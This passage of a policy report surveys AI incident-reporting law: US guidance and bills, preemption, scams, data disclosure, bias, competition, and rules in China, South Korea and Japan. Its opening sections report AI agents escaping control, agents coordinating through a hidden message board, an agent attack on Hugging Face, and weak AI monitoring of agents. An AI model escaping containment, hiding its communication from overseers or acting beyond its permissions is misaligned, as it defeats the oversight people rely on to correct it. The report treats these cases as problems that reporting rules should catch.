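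Some of this advice would have helped in 2026. A strict list of approved addresses should have kept Anthropic's model away from the State Department's real form. It is less clear whether a monitored gateway would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because it can have the same kind of flaw that let OpenAI's agents out. Limits on communication between agents might have exposed or prevented their hidden message board.

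The preparation stage also includes severity scores for incidents, practice drills, and a channel for outsiders to report problems to the developer. That channel could be very important when the victim notices the incident first, as Hugging Face did. Before relying on its controls, a developer should have both people and AI systems try to defeat them. It should use AI systems for this only where an agent that exceeded its instructions couldn't damage anything critical.

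The agencies also warn against relying only on other AI systems to monitor agents, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. But Chris Painter, president of METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors during tests because the volume of data is so large. According to Johnson, many researchers at these companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. If they are right, the developers missed most of them, and a duty to report known incidents would have revealed only a few.

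Hoefer notes that after an incident, the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did, a root-cause analysis and an after-action report. It also calls for senior executives to take part in deciding whether to restart a project. A developer that followed this advice would have far more to report than California's short incident form requires.

The guidance also recommends independent outside auditors. Critics have complained that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few small research organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established cybersecurity firms. These firms have more experience investigating break-ins, but that doesn't necessarily qualify them to judge why a model ignored its instructions.

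### The legal force of the October demand

The task force called reporting an obligation but didn't specify a penalty or any means of enforcement. A White House statement can't create a legal duty by itself, and the agencies' guidance is expressly voluntary. A company that kept an incident secret would therefore probably not break federal law unless one of the older rules on investors or personal data applied.

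The government has other ways to apply pressure. Commerce has already shown that it can use export controls against a particular model. It could also send companies a compulsory survey under the Defense Production Act, as it did in January 2024, which would have a firmer legal basis than a press statement. Even a voluntary report has to be truthful, because knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is a crime.

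Companies also need to know which events to report, and the two October documents don't cover the same ones. Hoefer points out that the task force is looking at breaches, hacks and jailbreaks as well as agents that act on their own. The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes an agent that follows an attacker's instructions. If a criminal tricked a model into hacking a bank, the task force would probably want to hear about it, but the agencies' guidance would treat it mainly as a cybersecurity incident.

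Michael's process could settle this by adopting one set of definitions. It could also set a deadline, since "immediately" leaves open whether a company may investigate first. These changes would make the demand easier to follow, but it would still need a statute to be binding.

### Bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack became public. Under the bill, as described in PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), the Commerce Department would decide which models the law covers and set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts. Developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. Commerce would then have 48 hours to report the most serious incidents to congressional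 leaders and committee chairs.

The bill covers dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents. If a developer found in testing that a model could help design a biological weapon, it might have to tell Commerce within a week, even if nobody had misused the model. Under the state laws, the developer could wait to disclose the same finding until its quarterly internal-use summary or the transparency report on release day.

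Much would depend on the thresholds. A low one might have covered the visa applications, while a high one could repeat California's problem of waiting for an injury. Moran's office said consulting developers would keep the rules technically realistic and avoid unnecessary burdens. Consultation would also give the companies influence over how much they have to report.

An agency can take years to make these decisions. CISA missed its statutory deadline for the final rule under the 2022 cyber incident reporting law, and then expected to finish in September 2026 (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). An AI law that named a few reportable events in its own text could take effect much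 sooner.

Senators are considering a different approach, a "duty of care" that would require AI companies to show that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Secretary of Commerce could ask for evidence of their precautions. The ten voluntary practices would then be an obvious measure of what is reasonable, and a company that had ignored them would need to explain why.

Anthropic has also been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require evaluators to have a license. This would give companies more protection than they had in June, when Commerce acted through export controls. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic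 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

None of these proposals, including Moran's bill, had become law by early December 2026. The Senate's duty of care was still under discussion, and Anthropic's text was a draft awaiting revision.

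### Attempts to override state laws

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years, without creating any federal reporting duty to replace the state rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the clause.

Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. In his executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and to make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. He also called on the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting and disclosure standard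 for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The commission regulates communications networks, so its authority over AI developers' safety reports is doubtful.

The order did not repeal any state law, and New York and Illinois both enacted their frontier AI laws after Trump signed it.

Supporters of a single national rule reasonably object to duplication. From January, a large developer may have to report one critical safety incident to four offices in three states, and more states could add their own requirements. A model usually reaches the whole country at once, so one large state can in effect set policy for people who never elected its legislators. Federal agencies also have classified information and technical staff that a state emergency office lacks.

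Duplicate reporting still adds little work under these three laws. The states use the same compute and revenue thresholds and nearly the same incident categories, so a developer could prepare one report within 72 hours and send it to all four offices. National expertise is the better argument. A federal agency that received every report could recognize the same failure at two companies and warn the rest, whereas California's act doesn't require its officials to warn anyone.

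The main argument for state action is that there is no federal alternative. States wrote the only American laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. They have also tried different incident deadlines and audit rules, and Congress could wait to see which of these work before choosing a national standard. However, the laws in all three states would miss the visa applications and probably the Hugging Face attack, so state experiments have not yet fixed the largest gap.

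Congress could require incident reports nationwide and let states keep additional duties such as audits. Developers would lose some of the uniformity they want, but a weak federal threshold would do less damage because states could still go further. Overriding the state laws entirely would be easier to justify if the federal duty covered at least as much as they do and carried penalties. If Congress overrode them today, developers would still have the Accord's deadlines for hiring auditors and writing standards, but no general legal duty to report a dangerous incident.

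## Competition, scams, personal data and bias

The state frontier laws and the federal proposals focus on mass casualties, cyberattacks and models that escape control. People are far more likely to encounter AI in a scam call, a leak of personal data or a rejected rental application. Frontier laws require few reports about these harms, but other laws often require them, usually from a company other than the model's developer.

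| Harm | Who must report | To whom | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams | Banks and other financial companies | US Treasury | Financial crime law |
| Use of personal data in training | Developers of generative AI | The public | California's AB 2013; EU AI Act |
| Theft or exposure of personal data | The organization responsible for the data | The people affected, and often a regulator | Data protection and breach laws |
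| Biased decisions | Providers of the most advanced models | AI Office | EU frontier duty |
| | Businesses that use automated decisions | The person affected | Colorado law, from 2027 |
| Market power | Companies that merge, or that an authority questions | Competition authorities | Merger and antitrust law |

### Scams below the catastrophic threshold

The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 includes "theft by false pretense", which means taking property by lying. An investment scam that an AI agent ran without meaningful human oversight would qualify only if it caused mass casualties or more than $1 billion in losses in a single incident.

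The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its report on 2025. Victims filed 22,364 complaints and lost $893 million, out of nearly $21 billion lost to all cyber-enabled crime, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The total recorded AI scam losses for the year would fall below California's threshold for a single incident.

Suppose the number grew, and criminals used a frontier model in 30,000 frauds in one year. Each victim loses $40,000, roughly the average in the FBI's figures:

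30,000 × $40,000 = $1.2 billion

The total exceeds the dollar threshold, but the other conditions are harder to meet. If unconnected criminals committed the frauds, each fraud has its own victim, date and offender. The largest loss might be $2 million, or 0.2% of the threshold, and the act gives no basis for adding it to the others.

The attorney general would have a better case if one gang had carried out all 30,000 frauds in a single campaign. But SB 53 does not define "incident", and courts have struggled with similar wording in insurance contracts. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, juries had to decide whether the two planes hitting the World Trade Center were one "occurrence" or two, and they reached different answers for different insurers.

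Even a single campaign might not qualify. If gang members chose the victims and took over the phone calls, the model had human supervision. The gang might also have cloned voices with a small specialized model, not a frontier model. The developer could then know about the whole campaign without having to file an incident report.

Under the EU's AI Act, serious harm to property is enough to require a report, so a provider might have to report an incident if it learned that its model had helped to cheat a family out of its savings. The Act doesn't specify how large the loss has to be, and the duty covers only the most advanced models.

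American banks have a clearer duty. A bank that detects a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more must generally report it to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network within 30 days. In November 2024, the network asked banks to label reports involving deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. A bank can see the transfer but usually can't tell which model produced a deepfake. The model's developer might be able to trace the account used to make it, but no frontier law requires the developer to tell the Treasury.

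The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) depends mostly on victims to come forward. It received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). The FTC found that nearly one in three concerned imposters, such as callers pretending to be from a bank. The agency sues fraudsters and the companies that help them, and teaches consumers to recognize scams. It brought 40 cases in fiscal year 2025, or about one for every 75,000 reports, although a single case can cover thousands of victims.

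Responsibility for countering scams is also spread across at least 13 federal agencies, which work largely independently of one another, according to GAO's *Government-wide Strategy Expeditiously Needed to Counter Scams* (2026).

Nobody knows how many scams involve AI. The FBI confirmed its use in $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams and said the true figure might be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. After allowing for unreported losses, Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. The group's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's totals, so it seems to have assumed that AI scams go unreported at the same rate as other scams. Its calculation can't correct for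 victims who file a complaint without realizing that the voice on the phone was synthetic.

Bengio and colleagues likewise found little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Developers could supply some of this data, such as the number of accounts they close for fraud. Some developers already publish reports on scams they have disrupted, but they choose which cases to describe.

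### What developers disclose about training data

Since 1 January 2026, the California law AB 2013 has required developers to document the data used to train their generative AI systems. SB 53's transparency report doesn't have to include this information. AB 2013 applies to systems released since January 2022 and available to Californians. A developer must post the documentation on its website before it releases a new system or a substantial modification of an old one.

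The documentation is a high-level summary. It must identify the sources or owners of the data sets, the types of data and the approximate number of data points. It must also state when the developer collected the data, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, and whether the data sets include personal information or copyrighted material.

In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The AI Office's template asks for more specific sources than California does:

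| | California: AB 2013 | EU: public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | Developers of generative AI, whatever their size | Providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones |
| Websites | Sources or owners of the data sets, in general terms | The top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content; for smaller companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer |
| Personal data | Whether the data sets contain any | Whether the provider used data from users of its own services |
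| When | Before release | By release, with updates for further training |

A woman who blogged about a serious illness could not find out from either a Californian disclosure or the EU summary whether a chatbot had learned from her posts. The Californian disclosure might show only that the training data included personal information from public websites. The EU summary might list the company that hosts her blog, if it was one of the largest sources.

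Both laws are more useful to publishers and researchers, who can see which kinds of sources a company used. Developers worry that detailed lists would reveal trade secrets, and xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court. A list of domains seems unlikely to let a rival copy a model, because it leaves out how the developer filtered and combined the data.

### Notices of personal-data breaches

Training disclosures cover data that a company meant to use. If someone steals or exposes personal data, breach laws apply to AI companies as they do to shops and hospitals. The EU's rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR):

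| Law | Notice to a regulator | Notice to the people affected |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Without undue delay, if the risk is high |
| California | Within 15 days of notifying consumers, if the breach affects more than 500 residents | Within 30 days of discovery |
| US health privacy law | Within 60 days if the breach affects 500 people or more; otherwise once a year | Within 60 days |

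The GDPR notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the organization's response, and estimate how many people and records are involved. An organization that doesn't yet have all the facts can send them in stages as it learns them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to regulators only when the risk is high.

The definitions of personal data matter as much as the deadlines. In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers active during a nine-hour period, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of their cards. All of this is personal data under the GDPR. California's breach law covers only listed combinations of data, such as a name with a full card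 number and security code, so it probably wouldn't have required a notice. An exposed conversation about a divorce might not require one either, unless it contained data on the list.

Still, these laws do more than SB 53 to make companies report breaches before anyone is harmed. A company that loses the passwords of 600 Californians has to notify them and the attorney general even if nobody misuses the passwords, while SB 53 requires a developer to report stolen model weights only after someone is hurt.

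### Bias as a serious incident in the EU

The fundamental-rights part of the EU's definition of a serious incident includes laws on data protection and on equal treatment at work, so a reporting duty on frontier AI developers can cover both misuse of personal data and discrimination.

Suppose an employer in Spain uses an advanced model to rank job applicants, and the model consistently ranks women below equally qualified men. The employer has probably broken EU equality law. Because the model led to the breach at least indirectly, its provider may have to notify the AI Office. A provider that has signed the code of practice would have 15 days to do so.

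The provider may never find out that the employer's rankings discriminate. The employer sees the rankings, while the provider might see only individual requests, and its contract may prevent it from reading those. Proving discrimination usually means comparing many applicants, and a court could take years to decide the case, so the provider has to judge whether a customer broke the law before a court has ruled. A cautious provider might report every credible complaint, while another might wait for a court judgment, which may never come.

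A second reporting duty in the AI Act suits this case better. Providers of "high-risk" systems, including hiring software, will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. EU legislators have postponed the rules for these systems, so for now reporting depends more on the duty that covers the most advanced general-purpose models.

### Colorado's rules on automated decisions

Under Colorado's original AI act, a business that discovered its high-risk system had discriminated against people would have had to notify the attorney general within 90 days, according to Workforce Bulletin. The act would also have required yearly impact assessments. Critics said these duties would stifle innovation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The replacement act does not require anyone to notify the attorney general of discrimination.

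The new act requires notices to consumers instead. It covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. Suppose a landlord in Denver uses software to score prospective tenants and rejects one of them on 1 March 2027. Under the text passed by the Colorado General Assembly, several duties follow:

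1. The software company must already have told the landlord about the tool's intended uses, known limitations and the kinds of data behind it.
2. Before using the score, the landlord must tell applicants about the software. A prominent public notice is enough.
3. By 31 March, the landlord must explain the decision and the software's role in it, and tell the applicant how to get more information.
4. If the applicant asks, the landlord must explain how to correct inaccurate personal data and offer a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".
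5. The landlord must keep records of compliance for at least three years.

These steps could help an applicant whose file contains somebody else's eviction. They are less useful for finding bias, because each applicant learns about only one decision and discrimination usually becomes visible only across hundreds. The landlord and the software company may have the data to detect it, but neither has to check for it or report the result to the state. Existing discrimination law still applies, and both can be liable according to their share of the fault.

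The act excludes a tool that answers questions in ordinary language, such as a general chatbot, if nobody markets or intends it for these decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use. A frontier developer can therefore avoid the act's documentation duties for an ordinary chatbot. An employer that uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway might still have to comply, because the exclusion doesn't apply when "a person" intends such a use.

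Only the attorney general can enforce these notice duties, and can seek penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a business generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year and assumed it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff time and no reports from companies, the department will depend heavily on complaints.

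The details were still unsettled this autumn. The Colorado Attorney General's office filed draft rules in August and must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027 (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for at least 12 months between publication of the rules and the start of the duties. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer and children's organizations asked for stronger rules.

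Colorado does require one annual report to the attorney general, under a separate chatbot law that also starts in January. Chatbot operators must protect minors, have procedures for users at risk of suicide, and report on whether their safeguards work. These rules cover some everyday harms, but not biased decisions.

California's new rules on automated decisions begin on the same day as Colorado's. They cover fewer businesses and systems, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. They apply only to businesses that have about $28 million or more in annual revenue or handle a lot of personal data, and only when the system substantially replaces human judgment. If the Denver landlord were in California and carefully reviewed each score before deciding, the rules wouldn't apply. Where they do apply, people can often opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human, which is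 a stronger right than Colorado's.

In 2028, California's privacy agency will also start collecting summary information about businesses' privacy risk assessments. This information may give officials a better overview than Colorado's individual notices, though it concerns privacy more than discrimination.

### How competition authorities gather facts

No frontier report covers market power. A system card can discuss biological weapons at length without mentioning who supplies the developer's chips or whether the developer may switch suppliers. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois must name a developer's main owners but need not disclose the terms of its contracts with them.

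Under competition law, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department before certain large mergers and acquisitions, but many technology deals fall outside this duty. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) cites an earlier study that found 616 such deals by five large technology companies in about a decade. AI has added to the problem because a large company can buy a minority stake in a developer, or hire a start-up's leading staff and license its technology without buying the start-up.

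The FTC filled part of the gap with section 6(b) of its founding statute, which lets it compel companies to answer questions even when it doesn't suspect a violation. In January 2024, it ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide their partnership agreements, the strategic reasons for the partnerships, the partnerships' effect on product releases and governance, and internal analyses of competition. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in January 2025.

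The study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested a total of more than $20 billion in exchange for equity, some rights to revenue, and varying degrees of consultation, control and exclusivity.

The developers also had to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer agrees to spend $3 billion of it on its cloud services, most of the investment comes back as sales. A smaller investor without data centers can't offer a similar deal.

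FTC staff identified three concerns. Cloud companies might limit other developers' access to computing power or skilled engineers. Contracts and incompatible technology might make it hard for developers to change cloud providers. And a cloud company might use its partner's confidential information to build competing models. The report drew no conclusion about whether anyone had broken the law.

Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, partly dissented from the report. His *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) stressed the technology's promise for innovation and economic growth. Three days later, President Trump made him chairman of the FTC. The agency has continued to use its power to demand information about AI. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies to report on the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. Since late 2024,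 the press has reported an FTC investigation of Microsoft that includes its cloud and AI businesses.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined several of the same partnerships. It cleared Microsoft's hiring of staff from the start-up Inflection and decided that Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic fell outside its merger rules. In March 2025, it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had considerable influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

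The European Commission also decided it couldn't review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger. It has since turned to the conduct of large companies, opening separate investigations in December 2025 into Meta's restrictions on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp and Google's use of publishers' content for AI.

These inquiries can obtain contracts and internal documents that would never appear in a safety report. But they are occasional, and their findings go out of date. Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic two months after the companies stopped supplying information to the FTC. A short yearly filing on exclusivity terms and cloud commitments would help authorities decide when to investigate. This filing would fit better in competition law than in a safety framework, since an emergency services office has no use for it.

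### Do reporting duties favor large companies?

Some critics worry that frontier reporting will weaken competition. *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'* (Reed, 2026) reports complaints that the leading AI companies want the Illinois law and that it raises barriers for start-ups. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network objected mainly to the yearly outside audit and considered the rest of the law defensible.

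This concern is generally reasonable. Much of the reporting work is the same for a large company and a small one, so it takes a bigger share of the small company's budget. If a safety framework, the necessary tests and an audit cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion.

However, companies below the states' $500 million revenue threshold don't have to do most of this work, including the Illinois audit. A start-up that builds an app on someone else's model usually has no obligations under these laws. The threshold applies to the previous year's revenue, so a company that grows past it has until the next calendar year to prepare.

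An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer or both are under common control, so a start-up can keep its exemption when a cloud company holds a minority stake in it. This makes the laws easier on new competitors, but it may also exempt a company that could easily afford to comply.

Reliable cost figures are scarce. The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate implied 330 hours a year for each company. At an assumed $200 an hour, that would cost $66,000, a trivial amount beside the cost of training a frontier model. A safety framework and an audit would cost considerably more. In Colorado, Crenshaw complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses.

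The everyday-harm laws may be harder on small companies than the frontier laws are. AB 2013 has no revenue threshold, so a three-person company that substantially modifies an open-weight model for public use has to describe the training data, even though it may not know what the original developer used. Colorado's act applies to businesses of every size and to nonprofits, whereas California's privacy rules exempt many of them. The EU lets smaller companies list fewer domains, which is a sensible compromise because they still disclose their main sources.

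Reports can also help competition. The California Legislature argued that transparency can advance it. Customers who can compare risk assessments may be more willing to buy from a less famous developer, but this benefit will be small while the assessments remain short and hard to compare. On balance, the frontier duties seem unlikely to protect large companies much from competition, because the heaviest duties apply only to them.

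### Sharing safety information among rivals

Safety reporting raises a different competition problem when developers exchange information directly. US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a similar rule. Exchanging information isn't illegal in itself, so the risk depends mostly on what the companies share and what they agree to do with it.

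If one developer warns the others about a new jailbreak, the warning helps them protect customers and reveals little about prices or plans. Sharing release dates, planned spending or the price of a new model would be much riskier, because the companies could use the information to compete less. An agreement to delay all new models until they passed a common test would be riskier still, even if the companies wanted to prevent an accident.

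In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the society couldn't justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The ruling doesn't make every joint safety standard illegal, but it makes a private agreement among AI developers to slow development hard to defend.

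Cybersecurity is a more encouraging precedent. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress added an explicit exemption the following year. A jailbreak warning resembles this kind of information, but details of a model's dangerous abilities might also reveal commercial plans. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which made the legal risk harder to judge.

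Compulsory reports to an agency avoid much of the antitrust problem because each developer reports under a legal duty rather than an agreement with a rival. But the state frontier laws don't require officials to pass warnings on to other developers, so developers still have a reason to talk to each other directly. Congress could protect those conversations with a narrow exemption that covered technical safety information but not prices, release dates or joint decisions to delay.

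### One regime for every harm, or several?

Supporters of a broad reporting regime can point out that everyday harms are already common. The FBI received more than 22,000 AI-related complaints in one year. The Californian law did not cover a real attack by 700 agents because the damage was too small. Matias and Zhang note that AI use is also growing in sensitive areas such as health care and online child safety. A law that applies only after 50 casualties will miss most of the harm in these areas.

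A broad regime could also connect harms that different agencies now see separately. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company, steals customer records and uses them in a scam. The company notifies its customers, a bank reports the transactions and a victim complains to the FTC. Each knows only part of what happened, and the developer might be the only one able to link all three harms to the same model.

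Supporters of narrow duties value clear definitions. A developer can usually tell whether someone has died, but may have to guess whether a customer's rankings broke equality law. The FTC's 3 million fraud reports average more than 8,000 a day, and even a small share of them could make the few reports about a model escaping control hard to find. Emergency officials also have no particular skill in judging lending data or cloud contracts.

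Colorado's experience is a political argument for a narrow scope. Its first AI act, which would have imposed a broad duty of care and required reports on discrimination, never took effect. Bengio and colleagues also narrowed their 2026 report to risks at the frontier, leaving out bias, privacy and copyright, partly because other bodies were already studying the broader effects of AI.

That division of labor works only if someone else covers the remaining harms. Existing laws cover breaches of personal data, with definite deadlines, and they apply to AI companies without needing a new office. The argument is much weaker for bias in the United States, where Colorado has dropped its only requirement to report discrimination to the state, and for scams, where developers' information rarely reaches the agencies that receive the complaints.

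Separate regimes with a few added duties therefore seem better than one regime for everything. Large developers could regularly tell the FTC how many accounts they have closed for fraud and describe the main methods used. Colorado could restore the requirement that businesses report discrimination within 90 days of discovering it, which would add no work for those that find none. Both reports would go to officials who already handle such cases, and Cal OES would not have to decide whether 30,000 scams are one incident.

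## Reporting rules in Asia and Australia and international agreements

Governments in Asia and Australia combine legal duties and guidance differently than Europe and the American states do. A company in China normally has to file a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. South Korea collects risk-management results from the developers of the largest models. Japan has an AI law, but it carries no penalties. Australia has announced reporting duties for frontier developers but hasn't passed them yet.

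### China: filing a service before release

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, and officials interpret this broadly enough to include ordinary chatbots. The measures exempt models that a company uses only internally, which California's internal-use summaries cover.

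The developer tests its training data and the model's answers, then sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Provincial officials try the service themselves before passing the file to the national office. The CAC calls this a filing but expects companies to complete it before launch, so it works much like a license. The CAC had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024.

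A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what to test. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state;
- discrimination;
- commercial wrongs, such as copying protected works or unfair competition;
- harm to individuals' rights, including their privacy and reputation;
- inaccurate answers in specialized services such as medical advice.

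Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer. Many of the questions it should answer concern Chinese politics, history and culture, so a developer can't pass by making its model avoid these subjects.

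The filing covers bias, privacy and competition, which the American frontier laws mostly leave out, but it is also a tool of political censorship. Severe risks get less attention. The 2024 version of the requirements told developers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it included no test for any of these.

"GB/T" marks a recommended standard, which companies are in principle free to ignore. But officials use this one to judge filings, so a developer that ignored it would struggle to launch. It therefore has more legal effect than the NIST AI RMF has under SB 53, which lets a developer explain why it doesn't use the framework.

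After release, a company that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The measures set no deadline for this report.

### China's one-hour and four-hour deadlines

China has much stricter deadlines for cybersecurity incidents. The CAC's incident-reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the main duties come from older laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and that the measures add a framework for classifying and reporting incidents.

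In China, companies that operate critical infrastructure have one hour to report a cybersecurity incident, and other network operators have four, according to Latham & Watkins' *China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*. The measures don't specify when this period begins, but the firm thinks it probably begins when the operator becomes aware of the incident, which was the CAC's earlier position. California normally gives a frontier developer 15 days.

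The rules apply to Chinese and foreign companies that run networks in China, but only to incidents that reach the "relatively large" level. An incident reaches that level if, for example, it leaks the personal information of more than a million people (Morgan Lewis, *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework*, 2025) or directly causes a loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000), far below the $1 billion threshold in SB 53.

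The measures define an incident by the harm to a network or its data, and have no category for AI. The cause can be an attack, human error or a software defect, according to DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements* (2025). An AI agent that broke into a Chinese company and copied two million customer records would trigger a report, whether or not anyone had told it to.

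The victim would have to file that report, because the duty falls on the operator of the damaged network. The agent's developer would have to report only if its own network in China had also suffered serious harm. Officials would learn about the break-in within hours, but they might not learn which model caused it. If the same agent escaped and damaged nothing, nobody would have to report it.

Under the measures, an operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan and reported as required can also receive a lighter penalty or none. GovAI recommended this kind of safe harbor for AI incidents.

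### China's voluntary safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework deals more directly with frontier risks. Version 2.0, which the standards committee TC260 released on 15 September 2025, keeps the structure of the 2024 edition but classifies risks more finely and adds principles for grading their severity, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and describe the framework as a roadmap for future standards. They say it shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI.

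Nobody has to follow the framework or report under it. But Chinese guidance can become a formal standard, as happened with the content rules when TC260's 2024 technical requirements became a national standard in 2025. If TC260 wrote a test for loss of control and the CAC used it to judge filings, developers could face a duty covering severe risks without any new law.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

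South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems above a training-compute threshold, which the government set by decree at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American states. The decree also limits the article to systems that use the most advanced technology and whose risks could widely and seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the act took effect, the Ministry of Science and ICT said that no existing model met all the conditions.

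A company with a covered system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and must have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It then submits the results to the ministry. Like California's internal-use summary, this submission goes to officials rather than the public, but it covers the company's risk management as a whole. Article 32 sets no deadline for reporting an individual incident, so a developer could handle a serious escape under its own procedures, and the ministry might first learn of it from the next submission.

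Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative, whose tasks include submitting these results. This gives officials someone in the country to contact and fine.

The fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. If a company fails to submit the results, the ministry must first investigate and order it to comply, and can fine it only if it disobeys. The ministry has also promised a grace period on fines of at least a year, until January 2027 or later, during which it plans to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths.

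For a frontier developer with billions in revenue, the order matters more than the fine, because the ministry can require a company to suspend a dangerous service.

### Japan: cooperation without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act became law in mid-2025 and took full effect that September. It requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures, but it sets no fines or compute threshold and does not require regular reports.

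Officials gather information through inquiries instead. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights or interests, and can then give the businesses involved guidance and advice. It also writes guidelines, which Article 13 says should reflect international norms.

In an early case, the Cabinet Office opened an inquiry in January 2026 into Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexualized images of real people. It asked X, the social network that offers Grok, to improve its safeguards, and the responsible minister said the company had not yet replied. Officials could ask again or turn to other laws, but the AI act did not let them penalize the company for failing to reply.

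One advantage of the Japanese approach is that an inquiry can cover any harm and any size of company, so the government didn't need to decide whether fake images were a catastrophic risk before asking about them. Companies may also speak more freely when their answers can't lead to a fine under the same law. But officials have to know about a problem before they can ask about it, and the act doesn't require developers to report problems that are still secret. Japan's data protection law fills a small part of this gap by requiring companies to report serious leaks of personal data within three to five days.

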